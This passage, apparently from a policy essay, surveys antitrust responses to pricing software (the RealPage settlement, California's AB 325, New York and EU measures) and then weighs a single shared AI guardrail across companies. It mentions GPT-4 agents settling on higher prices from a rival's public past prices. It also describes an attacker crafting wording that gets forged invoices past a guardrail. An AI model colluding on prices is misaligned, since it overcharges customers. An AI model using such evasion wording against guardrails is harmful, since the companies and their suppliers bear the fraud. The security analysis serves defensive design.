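Cases against pricing software have therefore mostly involved something the sellers share. The best-known American case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in 2024, alleging that it used landlords' private data to align their rents. Under the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage admits no wrongdoing but must, with narrow exceptions, stop using other landlords' private data when it recommends a rent. It can train its models on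 such data only if the data are at least a year old and don't come from active leases. It can't reward landlords for accepting its recommendations, and a court-appointed monitor checks that it complies. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

The judge also approved settlements with two landlords in the case, Greystar (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*) and LivCor (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*).

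The RealPage terms still allow the use of public asking prices. The GPT-4 agents needed only their rival's past prices, which customers could see too, so a similar order wouldn't have stopped them.

California went further with a law on common pricing algorithms. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight warning fuel companies about the law, quotes its main provisions. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price. It forbids using one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing somebody into adopting the price it recommends. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

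Two shops that gave each other's prices to the same language model might be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition, but they would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. If each shop had its own program, the definition probably wouldn't apply, because it covers only methods that two or more people use.

Adams James, Ohana and Smith conclude in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the law prohibits the same conduct as before and mainly makes it easier to bring a case. That could matter a good deal for AI agents, because plaintiffs whose case survives its first stage can get access to the agents' instructions and logs. Private suits over pricing tools are already under way. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports on a proposed class action against operators including Walmart, Marathon Petroleum and BP.

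Other American rules are narrower. New York State's law covers only rental housing. New York City's council voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*), but two sellers could obey that ban and still overcharge everyone. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that such vague, fragmented legislation leaves companies unsure what is allowed.

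European authorities have mostly relied on existing law. *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a 2016 ruling on Lithuanian travel agencies that shared a booking platform. The platform's administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in price-fixing unless they publicly distanced themselves or reported it. This standard doesn't require an explicit agreement, but it still requires a message that the firms knew about.

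A European Commission official said in July 2025 that several investigations of algorithmic pricing were under way. Another said in March 2026 that the Commission was reviewing pricing algorithms on a large scale for suspicious patterns. Poland is investigating whether banks used algorithms and a shared credit database to coordinate the cost of loans. Italy's inquiry into air fares found no evidence of unlawful collusion.

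EU rules on firms that jointly dominate a market offer another possible route. The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted article, reports that Commission guidelines adopted in September 2026 allow shared pricing algorithms to count as evidence of joint dominance. But the guidelines are about shutting out competitors, so they may not help against two sellers that charge too much. A regret audit of every seller would fit that case better because it doesn't require proof of an agreement.

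### One guardrail for everyone

A joint check can catch more combinations when it covers more activity, which is an argument for one guardrail across every company. That guardrail could detect a forger who sends one letter to each of a hundred firms, and once it found the first fraud, it could protect the other firms the same day.

Such a guardrail would also hold confidential data from competitors and advise all of them, which is worryingly similar to what RealPage did. Even a refusal could reveal a competitor's data. For example, if the guardrail blocks a company's order because a rival has just bought the last safe quantity of a chemical, the company learns about that purchase.

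A shared guardrail is also a more valuable target. Suppose it costs an attacker $100,000 to find a wording that gets a forged $40,000 invoice past a guardrail. If only one company uses that guardrail, an attacker who sends one such invoice loses $60,000. If 1,000 companies use it, the same wording could bring in $40 million. The defenders would also have to fix the flaw only once, so a lot depends on whether they fix it before the attacker can use it widely. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, and an agent could send a thousand invoices in minutes.

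Running the guardrail on many computers solves only part of this problem. In the simulated town, separate checks protected the organisations from a dishonest host, but every check applied the same rule. If that rule had omitted arson, every organisation would have allowed it. Copies of one Predictor would likewise all miss the same things, so a shared system would still need checkers that differ from one another.

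A safer arrangement might be for each company to keep its own guardrail and add a shared one that can block actions but can't overrule a company's refusal. If the shared guardrail missed something, a company would be no worse off than without it, provided the company hadn't relaxed its own checks. The shared guardrail could still block too much, and its operator could stop any company's payments.

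The companies would also have to decide whether payments continue when the shared guardrail is unavailable. Continuing gives an attacker a reason to take the guardrail offline first, but stopping means a fault at one provider could leave thousands of suppliers unpaid.
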